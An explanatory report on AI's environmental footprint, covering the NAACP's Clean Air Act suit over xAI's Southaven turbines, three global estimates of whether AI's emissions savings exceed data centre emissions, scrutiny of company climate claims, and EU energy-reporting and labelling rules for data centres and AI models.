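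To estimate the harm, researchers would measure what leaves the chimneys hour by hour and use a weather model to calculate how much it raises pollution at each home. They would then estimate the resulting illness from the risk per unit of pollution found in large health studies. Ozone makes this harder because it forms over several hours, so the highest levels may occur miles downwind. The permit process requires the air modelling but not the illness estimate, so even getting a permit would not have produced one.

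xAI says that monitoring data and expert modelling show that the turbines have not broken federal air standards and won't. It adds that the area officially meets the standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The NAACP agrees that Southaven's county has that official status, but says that monitors there and in Memphis have recorded ozone above the limit for several years. Both statements can be true, because the official status doesn't change automatically when readings rise.

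The disagreement matters legally because, according to the NAACP, Mississippi's plan requires a new major source to obtain emissions offsets before construction wherever measured pollution exceeds the limit, whatever the area's official status. The American Lung Association gave both counties an F for ozone in 2024, before the first turbine reached Southaven. The plant therefore added pollution to an area that already had too much, but the ozone problem doesn't show that xAI caused harm.

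NAACP members have described how the plant affects their daily lives. A nurse who lives less than a mile away wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple five and a half miles away use their garden less and invite relatives over less often, because one of them has been in hospital with breathing problems. These accounts help to establish the personal stake in the case that members need in order to sue, but they are not medical evidence that the turbines made anyone ill. Other residents have brought a separate class action over the noise, which they say is nearly constant, has disrupted their sleep and has lowered the value of their homes.

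### The rulings of October 2026

The Justice Department asked in June to join the case and have it dismissed. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join but could not end the lawsuit. Under the Clean Air Act, federal or state officials can block a citizen's lawsuit by bringing their own case against the polluter and pursuing it diligently. The EPA has brought no case against xAI, although Earthjustice says the agency had ruled that such turbines need permits before they run. Brown wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue when governments decline to enforce the Act "for whatever reason".

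On 30 October she rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her three grounds:

- The Act gives the NAACP the right to sue.
- The turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan.
- The citizen-suit provision is constitutional. It doesn't take executive power from the president or unlawfully hand government power to private parties.

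The second ground weakens xAI's defence most, because the exemption depended on the turbines being mobile. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that this view did not bind the court. The letter could still help xAI, because judges may consider a polluter's good faith when they set a penalty.

The constitutional question is closer. The government's best point is that the penalties go to the Treasury rather than the neighbours, which makes the lawsuit look like public law enforcement by a private group. Brown answered that citizens sue in their own name and seek penalties that redress harm to themselves. In a 2000 water pollution case, the Supreme Court similarly reasoned that penalties protect neighbours by deterring further violations. In 2025 it declined to hear two cases in which companies argued that such lawsuits are unconstitutional,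 but those refusals don't settle the question.

These rulings matter beyond Southaven because the United States has not joined either of the regional treaties that guarantee access to court in environmental cases. If the government could dismiss citizens' lawsuits at will, Americans could enforce the Clean Air Act against a polluter only if the government allowed it.

### The arguments for the plant

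Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, defends the project by citing $20 billion of investment, jobs and electricity rates. In a letter that the government quoted in court, he wrote that a shutdown "would create an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". The investment figure is a poor guide to the local benefit, since much of what an AI company spends goes on chips made elsewhere and a finished data centre employs few people for its size. Tax revenue can be significant, though, and a data centre that generates its own power doesn't make other customers pay for new power stations. The state also argues that the lawsuit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*.

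The federal government bases its argument on national security. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, said Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran, and called its continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". xAI told the appeal court that Grok "would effectively cease to function" if the judge stopped the turbines, and that the site also supports Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

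Brown called the national security argument irrelevant to whether the government could dismiss the case. It will probably carry more weight when she considers the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines before a full trial, because judges weigh the public interest in such decisions. Even then, it would support a gradual shutdown or better pollution controls, not leaving the turbines as they are. xAI fitted catalysts to some turbines while running the plant, so a judge could order more catalysts without cutting off Grok.

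### Appeals, permits and what is undecided

In August Brown said she intended to refuse the dismissal, and the government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit before she issued a written decision. The appeal court declined to pause the case, and Brown called the appeal premature. On 23 October the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the lawsuit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". She had rejected that argument four days earlier, so the government may have filed the claim to have something to appeal.

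Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reported on 24 October that Brown had not decided whether xAI violated the Act and that the NAACP's 6 May request for an injunction was still pending. The 30 October decision settled the "mobile" argument but made no finding of liability.

The first turbines reached their twelve-month limit in August 2026. Because the permanent plant was late, the regulator let xAI run some of the temporary turbines for five more months, until around the turn of the year for the first to arrive. Removing them would leave less for an injunction to stop, but xAI could still face penalties for the days they ran without permits.

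xAI is also planning a third data centre, Colossus 3, less than a mile from the turbines. When the NAACP sued in April, the company had not said publicly how it would power it.

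## Whether the savings exceed the footprint: three global estimates

AI could cut more emissions than data centres cause, but only if companies adopt it faster than they do now and the economic growth it brings doesn't cancel the savings. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) and Stern, Romani and colleagues' *Green and intelligent* (2025) both estimate that the potential savings in 2035 are at least twice the footprint. Ye, Tol and Wang's *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a model of the economy and the climate that runs to 2100, and finds that AI adds between 0.1°C and 0.8°C of warming if climate policy stays weak.

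### The IEA's estimate: spreading today's AI more widely

The IEA began with AI uses that companies have already tried, such as controlling heating or planning lorry routes, and drew on case studies of what they save. It then estimated how widely each use could spread by 2035, based largely on how digital each sector's equipment is. The potential savings came to 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 4% of the energy sector's emissions.

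Industry and transport contribute most of the savings. Energy-intensive industries could save 2% to 6%, while highly digital factories that make machinery could save more than 10%. Lorry fleets supply about a third of the transport savings, assuming 50% to 70% of them use AI, depending on the country. In buildings, the agency cites savings of around 10% from better control of heating and cooling, but few homes have the necessary sensors. That figure looks reasonable because the more rigorous field tests of such controllers cut costs by an average of 13% in commercial buildings.

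The estimate leaves out breakthroughs, such as new battery materials. It also counts only savings by energy users, so savings from repairing methane leaks would be extra. But the IEA sees no momentum towards adoption on this scale and warns that the effect in 2035 "could be marginal".

### How much adoption would cover the footprint

The IEA now expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, twice as much as today. That is a quarter of 1.4 billion, so companies would have to achieve a quarter of the potential savings to cover the footprint. The break-even point moves if the assumptions change:

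- **Faster growth in AI.** Agency staff writing in RiEnergia gave 500 million tonnes for a rapid adoption case, which raises the break-even to 36%.
- **Hardware and buildings.** The 350 million tonnes covers electricity only. If making the equipment and buildings accounts for 30% of the full footprint, as in the 2021 estimate for all digital technology, the total is again 500 million.
- **AI alone.** AI-focused sites will use about half of all data centre electricity in 2030, on the agency's projections. Covering only their share would take about 13% of the potential.

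The IEA also calculated how widely industry would have to adopt AI for the emissions savings to match data centre emissions, using an earlier and slightly lower projection of those emissions. Adoption would have to reach around a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry.

This seems possible by 2035, because companies have a financial reason to do it. The IEA estimates that AI could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. But skills and data are still scarce, and policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of global energy demand. Nobody has good figures on how widely companies use these tools, so it is hard to tell how close the world is to a quarter.

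### What economic growth does to the savings

The break-even calculation leaves out the extra energy people will use if AI makes workers more productive, since they will earn more and buy more. Working with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the IEA estimated the productivity gain task by task. It found that AI-driven growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. Energy demand would grow less than the economy because most of the gain comes in office work and in rich countries, where an extra dollar of output takes less energy.

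The agency estimates that well-documented AI uses could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that final users consume. The table subtracts those savings from the growth effect, so a negative number means that AI lowers energy use overall.

| Share of potential savings achieved | Growth adds 1% | Growth adds 2.5% | Growth adds 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2.0% | −0.5% | +1.0% |
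| Half | −0.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| A quarter | +0.25% | +1.75% | +3.25% |

Achieving a quarter of the savings would offset the data centres' energy use, but in the bottom row, energy use would rise in every column. The percentages are only roughly comparable because "energy demand" may include energy lost in power stations, which final consumption excludes.

The growth effect and the savings both depend on how widely people use AI, but they depend on different users. Growth comes mainly from office workers, who can start using a chatbot in a day, while the savings come from factories, lorries and heating systems, which take years to upgrade. Fast growth with slow savings is therefore quite likely.

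The potential saving of 1.4 billion tonnes is 4% of energy sector emissions in 2035, which implies total emissions of about 35 billion tonnes. If emissions rose in line with energy demand, AI-driven growth would add 350 million to 1.4 billion tonnes. Data centres would add another 350 million, for a total of 700 million to 1.75 billion, so breaking even would take between 50% and 125% of the potential saving instead of a quarter. This is probably too pessimistic, because much of the growth would be in countries with fairly clean electricity, and the growth estimate may already include some data centre demand. The IEA also finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

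Rebound effects could further reduce the savings. Self-driving cars might use 20% less fuel per kilometre, according to the IEA, but they could also draw people away from buses and trains. If total driving rose by 25%, the fuel saving would disappear, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where extra use cancels the whole saving or more. The IEA modelled low and high rebound effects, but it considers the upper limit unknown.

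### Stern's estimate: faster adoption of clean technology

Stern and colleagues, from the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, looked for savings elsewhere. They estimated how far AI could speed up the switch to cleaner products in three sectors that cause nearly half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. New products tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. The team placed each product on its curve as follows:

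1. They rated how affordable, attractive and easy to obtain the product is, each on a five-step scale.
2. They weighted the ratings by their importance in the sector. Price counts most in electricity, for example.
3. They matched each combined score to a market share, using the history of similar products.
4. They rated the product for 2035 with and without AI, and credited AI with the difference in market share.

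The estimate also includes gains in efficiency, such as cars that carry more people. The savings total 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, counting other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide.

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Savings in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more power | 1.8 billion tonnes |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18–50% of the market, up from 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 billion tonnes |
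| Cars | More sharing, cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 billion tonnes |

One estimate puts data centre emissions at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Offsetting them would take 7% to 50% of the emissions savings from AI.

The electricity figure looks high. Better forecasts don't increase the wind, so most of the gain would have to come from power that grids now waste, with some from better control of turbines. In March 2026 Great Britain turned down about 17% of its potential wind power, and using all of it would have raised output by about 20%. But that was on a very congested network, and software can't replace all the missing transmission lines. A 20% gain worldwide is closer to an upper limit than a likely result.

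The food figure is even more speculative. It assumes AI will find proteins that taste better than today's meat substitutes and, at the top of the range, cost no more than meat. Without food, the total falls to about 2.3 billion tonnes, still above the highest data centre estimate. If AI also delivered only half of the electricity savings, the total would be 1.4 billion tonnes, slightly below that estimate.

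Stern and colleagues criticise earlier industry estimates for not disclosing their full methods. Their own estimate has a published technical annex, but Systemiq holds the underlying data privately, so outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation. The estimate also leaves out rebound effects and the use of AI in high-emission activities. Stern and colleagues argue that the true savings are probably larger, because AI could also speed up investment and free up power for carbon capture. That argument is one-sided, since the effects they left out could also increase emissions.

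### The climate-economy model: AI to 2100

Ye and colleagues added AI to DICE, a model that the economist William Nordhaus developed to weigh the costs of climate change against the costs of preventing it. In DICE, the economy produces goods and emissions, the emissions warm the planet, and the warming destroys part of what the economy produces. The researchers added an AI sector with four effects:

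- It speeds up productivity growth and lets machines do more of the work.
- Its equipment causes more emissions per dollar invested than other equipment.
- It lowers emissions across the economy at no extra cost. The researchers set this saving at 3 billion tonnes in 2035, roughly midway between the IEA's estimate and Stern's.
- It reduces the damage from warming, for example through better flood warnings.

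Leaving out emissions from land use, the emissions in any year are

emissions = (1 − share AI saves) × (1 − share climate policy cuts) × (ordinary equipment × its carbon intensity + AI equipment × its carbon intensity)

where carbon intensity here means emissions per dollar of equipment.

The researchers ran the model for two futures, one in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing did and one in which it resembles an industrial revolution. The table shows the results under weak climate policy, with a world carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, to about $43 in 2100. The savings row is the difference between the other figures.

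| In 2100, with weak climate policy | No AI | AI like past computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Emissions from a larger economy | – | +12.8 billion tonnes | +21.2 billion tonnes |
| Emissions from computing | – | +9.9 billion tonnes | +40.4 billion tonnes |
| Savings from using AI | – | −8.3 billion tonnes | −12.3 billion tonnes |
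| Total emissions | 61.8 billion tonnes | 76.2 billion tonnes | 111.1 billion tonnes |
| Warming since pre-industrial times | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

The computing figures are probably too high. Ye and colleagues start the AI sector's emissions at 220 million tonnes, based on estimates for data centres around 2020. The IEA puts the electricity emissions of all data centres at 180 million tonnes in 2024, when AI was only part of their workload. In the industrial revolution case, computing in 2100 would emit more than all the fuel the world burned in 2024 did.

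The conclusion would hold even if computing caused no emissions, because the larger economy would still add 12.8 billion tonnes in the milder case, against savings of at most 8.3 billion. To cancel the extra emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% in the milder case and 90% in the industrial revolution case.

The assumption about climate policy matters more. Without AI, the model reaches 3.4°C of warming by 2100, while the IEA expects 2.4°C under the policies in place in October 2024. Each extra dollar of growth therefore causes more emissions in the model than it would in the IEA's outlook. The 0.1°C and 0.8°C figures show what AI could do in a world that does little to cut emissions, and they are not forecasts.

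### What a carbon tax changes

Ye and colleagues also ran the model with stronger policies. They express the climate damage from AI as a permanent loss of consumption (the goods and services people enjoy) and compare that loss with the welfare AI adds.

| | Weak policy | Best carbon tax | Warming limited to 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate cost, AI like past computing | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Share of AI's benefit lost | 21% | 4% | 11% |
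| Climate cost, AI like an industrial revolution | 23.2% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Share of AI's benefit lost | 27% | 1% | 3% |

The "best" tax is the one that maximises welfare in the model. It removes 82% of the climate cost in the first future and 96% in the second. In both futures the tax is $105 a tonne in 2050, about eight times the price under weak policy. It would have to apply worldwide, and no such tax is expected.

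The tax removes most of the cost but not most of the warming. With it, the planet still warms by 2.8°C by 2100 if AI resembles past computing and by 3.3°C if it resembles an industrial revolution, compared with 2.6°C with the best tax and no AI. The model allows the extra warming partly because it assumes that AI will help people adapt. Anyone who doubts this or cares about losses that consumption doesn't measure has reason to prefer the 2°C limit.

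Estimates of climate damage affect the results more than any other assumption the researchers varied. With a much higher damage estimate from a recent review, the climate cost of the milder kind of AI slightly exceeds its benefit under weak policy, but falls to 8% of the benefit under the best tax.

Stricter climate policy also makes AI investment more attractive in the model, because a less damaged economy gives better returns. Under a 2°C limit, the best rate of AI investment in 2100 is 12.7% of output in the industrial revolution case, compared with 5.1% under weak policy. These are the rates an ideal planner would choose, and they don't predict how companies would react to a tax.

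### Why the three estimates disagree

| | IEA | Stern and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2035 | 2035 | To 2100 |
| Savings in 2035 | 1.4 billion tonnes | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes | 3 billion tonnes |
| Growth from AI | A separate estimate in 2026 | Left out | Included |
| Climate policy | Today's policies | Pledges countries have announced | A low carbon price |
| Adoption | Needs new policies | Ambitious | Automatic as AI grows |

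The size of the savings is not the main disagreement. Ye and colleagues accept a saving more than twice the IEA's and assume that achieving it takes no effort or cost. If adoption is slower, AI looks worse in their model.

Growth and the time horizon explain most of the gap, because small differences in growth compound. If AI added 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, the economy would be 3% larger after ten years and 16% larger after fifty. If it added 2.3 points, the economy would be 25% larger after ten years and three times as large after fifty. An estimate that stops in 2035 therefore misses most of the growth effect. Even so, growth at the upper end of the IEA's own range would be enough to cancel the savings by 2035.

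Climate policy determines how much harm the economic growth does. With clean electricity and electric transport, a larger economy doesn't have to emit much more. Whether AI's savings exceed its footprint in 2035 depends mostly on how quickly companies adopt energy-saving uses of AI. By 2100, it depends mostly on how quickly the world stops burning fossil fuels.

### The evidence behind company claims

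According to Stern and colleagues, a study by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC estimated that AI could cut world emissions by 1.5% to 4% by 2030, and one by Google and the consultancy BCG estimated 5% to 10%. Neither study went through peer review.

Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, traced Google's 5% to 10% estimate to a 2021 blog post in which BCG extrapolated it from "experience with clients". Google still used the figure in an April 2025 policy paper aimed at the European Union.

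Joshi, an energy analyst, collected 154 claims of climate benefits from eight prominent sources and checked what each cited. The sources were four Microsoft publications, Google's 2025 environmental report, two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI* and the paper by Stern and colleagues.

| Evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Company publications | 29% |
| Published academic papers | 26% |
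| Media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |

Some of the citations were very weak. The IEA cited a cost-estimating company's website for its claim that AI tools can prevent up to 50% of building material waste, but the website gave no evidence. The IEA's claim that AI cut a cruise line's fuel use by 5% came from a site with no named writers.

The review covered written claims, not the modelling behind the large totals, so it doesn't refute the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes. In *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax*, the Green Web Foundation, one of the campaign groups that commissioned the review, calls 74% of the claims "unproven". But 74% is the share that didn't cite a published academic paper, and a claim without such a citation may still be true. Joshi also describes Stern's result as a 36% reduction in global emissions, whereas the 36% is the share of the gap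 between the current path and an ambitious one that AI would close in the three sectors.

One of the best examples in the review is Google's Solar API, which uses AI to assess roofs for solar panels. Google reported that the tool would help its partners cut 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times what running it emitted. But the 6 million tonnes is the full benefit of the panels, many of which people would have installed anyway. If the tool was responsible for only 5% of them, it saved 300,000 tonnes, which would still be 300 times its footprint. Google's claim is therefore exaggerated, but the tool could easily be worthwhile.

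Joshi's more important finding is that 150 of the 154 claims concern what he calls traditional AI, such as programs that forecast wind or recognise images. The other four involve general chatbots, and none of them came with proof of a substantial cut in emissions. He argues that companies use the savings from traditional AI to excuse the footprint of generative AI. He cites projections by the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

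The uses of AI covered earlier support this argument. The British solar forecast needed six graphics chips, and developing the UN's methane model emitted at most 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Neither required a gigawatt-scale data centre. Comparing total savings with total emissions can therefore show whether AI as a whole cuts more emissions than it causes, but it can't justify building any particular data centre.

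The 97% figure makes the line between the two kinds of AI look clearer than it is, though. Joshi counted narrow generative tools, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional AI. Some of AI's electricity also probably goes to advertising and social media feeds, which have long relied on older methods. General-purpose models might speed up energy research or write better control software, but Joshi found little evidence of this in the claims reviewed.

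### AI in oil and gas extraction

Joshi points out that oil and gas companies use AI to speed up exploration and extract more fuel. Critics argue that this could wipe out the savings, because cheaper extraction lowers prices and people then burn more.

None of the three estimates settles the question. Stern and colleagues left out high-emission uses of AI, and the model that Ye and colleagues used has no separate energy sector, so cheaper oil can't appear in it. The IEA offers only an illustration, which supposes that the price of crude oil falls by $10 a barrel:

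1. Prices of fuels such as petrol and diesel would fall by 2% to 11%, depending on the region.
2. People use 1% to 3% more transport fuel when its price falls by 10%, so use would rise by between 0.2% and about 3%.
3. The extra emissions would equal those of 20 million cars.

At 4.6 tonnes per car, the American average, that is about 92 million tonnes a year. This is about a quarter of the emissions the agency expects from data centres in 2035, or 7% of the potential savings. The agency did not estimate how far AI would lower the price, so the effect could be much smaller or larger.

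An estimate based on barrels of oil gives a similar scale. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels a day, and burning one emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If AI raised world oil output by 1%, burning the extra oil would emit about 157 million tonnes a year. When a company pumps more oil, some of it displaces other producers' oil, so world emissions rise by less than its extra barrels emit. If half of the extra barrels displaced other oil, the increase would be about 78 million tonnes.

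AI also helps oil and gas companies find methane leaks and run gas-fired power stations more efficiently. But they have a stronger financial reason to extract more fuel than to repair leaks. They may also adopt AI faster than the electricity companies that could use it to cut emissions. The IEA notes that oil and gas companies offer salaries close to those in the technology industry, while regulated utilities may struggle to compete for specialists.

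## The European Union's energy reporting rules for data centres and AI models

Two EU laws require companies to record energy use related to AI. Data centres above a certain size must report their energy and water use every year, and developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those used in chatbots, must document how much energy the models use. Neither law limits consumption. Only about a third of data centres reported in the first round, and the public can see almost nothing about individual sites or models.

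### Who has to report what

| | Data centres | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation | AI Act |
| Who | Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Developers of general-purpose models |
| What | Energy, water, reused heat and renewable power | Known or estimated energy use |
| To whom | A European database, sometimes through a national one | The EU's AI Office or national authorities, if they ask |
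| What the public sees | National and EU-wide figures | Nothing on energy |
| Penalty | Each country decides | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the detailed reporting rules for data centres. Operators file a separate report for each site by 15 May, covering the previous calendar year. The first reports were due in September 2024.

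The directive also requires governments to make operators publish their main figures themselves, but it exempts trade secrets. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the data centre trade association, says operators must report even if their country has not properly put the directive into national law. Operators in such a country may face no fine for failing to report.

### A report from a 5-megawatt site

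Suppose a site has 5 megawatts of computing equipment, which draws about 3 megawatts on average. The operator enters the amounts in the second column, and the database calculates the indicators.

| | Amount in a year | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for the whole site | 33,800 MWh | |
| Energy for computing | 26,000 MWh | PUE: 33,800 ÷ 26,000 = 1.30 |
| Water taken in | 10,400 cubic metres | 10,400 ÷ 26,000 = 0.40 litres per kWh |
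| Waste heat reused | 1,690 MWh | 1,690 ÷ 33,800 = 5% |
| Renewable energy | 30,000 MWh | 30,000 ÷ 33,800 = 89% |

The operator must also break down its renewable energy by source. Here, 26,000 MWh is covered by guarantees of origin, which are certificates that a renewable plant somewhere generated that much power. Long-term contracts supply 3,900 MWh and rooftop solar panels supply 100 MWh.

The water figure leaves out indirect use. If power plants consume 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, as in the earlier cooling example, generating this site's electricity consumes about 37,000 cubic metres of water, more than three times what the operator reports.

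The Commission and the national government can see all the numbers a data centre reports, but the public sees them only as part of a national figure. The Commission withholds breakdowns that cover fewer than three sites.

### What the first round produced

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants, counted reports from 770 data centres, 35% of an estimated 2,199.

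| | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |

Six countries supplied no usable data. Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it.

The 35% figure may be too high. Only 608 of the sites were known to be above the 500-kilowatt threshold, which is 28% of the estimated total. The others were smaller or did not give their size. The estimated total is rough, because no government could say how many data centres its country had and the consultants relied partly on a voluntary directory.

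The 770 sites reported using an average of 19.8 million kWh each, or about 15 TWh in total. EU data centres used 68 TWh in 2024, according to *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026), so the sites' total is roughly a fifth of that.

Some operators had a reasonable excuse for incomplete reporting. More than half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, which rent space to customers who bring their own servers. The customers control much of the data, and contracts may stop the operator from sharing it. Other operators reported late or had trouble uploading their files.

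The consultants judged the data from about 77% of the reporting sites reliable. Simon Hinterholzer, who works at one of the firms behind the assessment, said in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* that some sites had reported more energy use for their computers than for the whole building.

The averages also appear to contain errors. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of equipment capacity and 15.5 million kWh of computing energy, which would mean the equipment ran at about 10% of capacity. The medians give about 48%. Some operators probably entered watts instead of kilowatts.

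Efficiency is hard to estimate from the reported data. Dividing average total energy by average computing energy gives a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.28, but the medians give 1.48, probably because large sites are more efficient and count for more in the averages. For water, the averages give 1.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, about twelve times the 0.12 given by the medians. A few sites that use a lot of water could explain the difference, as could errors in the data.

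Renewable energy looks better, at a weighted average of 87% of consumption, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. But about three-quarters of that renewable energy is counted through certificates called guarantees of origin, and on-site panels and turbines supply only about 0.2% of the energy used.

Participation may have fallen since. Mereu cites an unnamed Commission official as saying that only half of the 770 sites required to report did so in 2026. But 770 is the number that reported in the first round, not the number required to do so, so it is unclear what the official meant.

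### The confidentiality clause

The 2024 regulation requires the Commission and governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It classifies this information as commercially sensitive, which gives officials grounds to refuse public requests for it.

In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced the confidentiality clause to lobbying. In its December 2023 draft, the Commission said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, suggested the same article making data on individual sites confidential. The final text included it almost word for word. An EU official replied that the Commission had analysed many comments on the topic and followed its usual practice, and the Commission maintains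 that confidentiality was always part of its proposal.

The directive supports the Commission's position on the database, because it provides for publication only in aggregated form. But the clause also settles every request for information in advance. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that it could breach EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, which requires officials to weigh the public interest before they withhold information as a commercial secret. Kristina Irion, an information law scholar, said officials should decide case by case.

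The 5-megawatt site shows why it makes sense to decide case by case what to disclose. Its installed power and energy use together show that its equipment runs at about 59% of capacity, which might be useful to a competitor or a customer negotiating a price. The neighbours have a much greater interest in its water use, 10,400 cubic metres, which reveals much less about the business. When Uruguay's environment ministry called such water figures an industrial secret, a court ordered their release.

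People close to the Commission say it fears that operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site. About two-thirds of operators did not report even though these figures were kept confidential, but publication could still have reduced reporting further.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that the Commission intended to keep the clause largely intact when revising the regulation.

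### What AI developers must document

The AI Act's energy duty is one item in an annex, which requires developers to include a model's "known or estimated energy consumption" in their technical documentation. If they don't know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing they used.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but might reach 40% of that in practice. Training would then take about 7 million chip-hours and use about 9 million kWh, at the 1.28 kWh per chip-hour implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the chips reached only 20%, the energy estimate would double, so two honest developers could report different figures for similar models.

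The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but not the energy duty, which belongs to the separate rules for general-purpose models.

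The main criticism is that only the authorities receive the reported information. Providers don't have to give a model's energy figure to companies that build products on it, so those companies can't use the figure to choose between models. Google and Mistral AI published their figures voluntarily. De Vries-Gao, who has estimated AI's footprint in several studies, told Schmidt and Joyner that "public information is extremely limited".

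A model's energy use reveals how much computing went into it, and therefore roughly what it cost, so developers can object to disclosing it. But outsiders already estimate computing and cost, and regulators could publish the energy figures after a delay.

The annex asks for the energy figure as part of the description of how the developer built the model, so the figure seems to cover training but not everyday use or most experiments. If the current figures were published, people would therefore learn less from them than campaigners hope.

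The Act also sets no cap on energy use. A cap on each model would be easy to avoid by splitting work between models, and it would penalise one efficient model that replaces several wasteful ones. Limits on data centres are more practical, and the EU is moving slowly towards them.

### Labels in 2027 and limits later

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that would give each data centre above the threshold a public label, like those on fridges. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

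*Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, summarises the July draft, under which each site gets one grade from A to G for PUE and another for water. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. The PUE grades range from an A for 1.15 or less to a G for more than 1.90, and the water grades from an A for at most 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour to a G for more than 1.00 litres.

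The 5-megawatt site, with a PUE of 1.30, would get a C for energy on the scale in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026). A 50-megawatt site with the same ratios would get the same grades. The grades also depend on operators' self-reported data, and the Commission will not consider partial audits until a review due by the end of 2028.

According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a consultation on minimum standards runs until 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on it, so Mereu is too early in expecting the standards to be binding by then.

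Mereu lists the limits under discussion. Existing sites would need a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.5 by 2030, and new ones would have to be designed for a PUE below 1.3. Sites could use at most 0.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour and would have to run entirely on renewable energy.

The 5-megawatt site would meet the PUE limit if it already exists but narrowly miss it if it is new, and it would narrowly meet the water limit. It would fail on renewable energy, but if certificates count, it could comply by buying enough to cover 3,800 MWh a year. At €1 per MWh, these would cost €3,800 a year and would not change the power the site draws.

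Mereu also warns that a site running on fossil fuels could use certificates to get a green label. That risk looks smaller for the grades, since in the July draft they cover only PUE and water. The label shows the energy source separately, with a stricter indicator for power that comes from new plants and is matched to the time of use.

Some countries already limit data centres' power usage effectiveness (PUE). Germany requires existing data centres to reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030, and the Netherlands requires 1.2 or less for new ones.

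### Industry's objections

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) that a single scale for the whole EU is unfair because a site in southern Spain faces the same criteria as one in Finland. This is a fair complaint if the label is meant to show how well an operator runs its site, but if it is meant to show how much energy the site needs, the Spanish site should get a worse grade because it uses more. The Commission says the scheme should help people compare sites in the same region, which partly avoids the problem.

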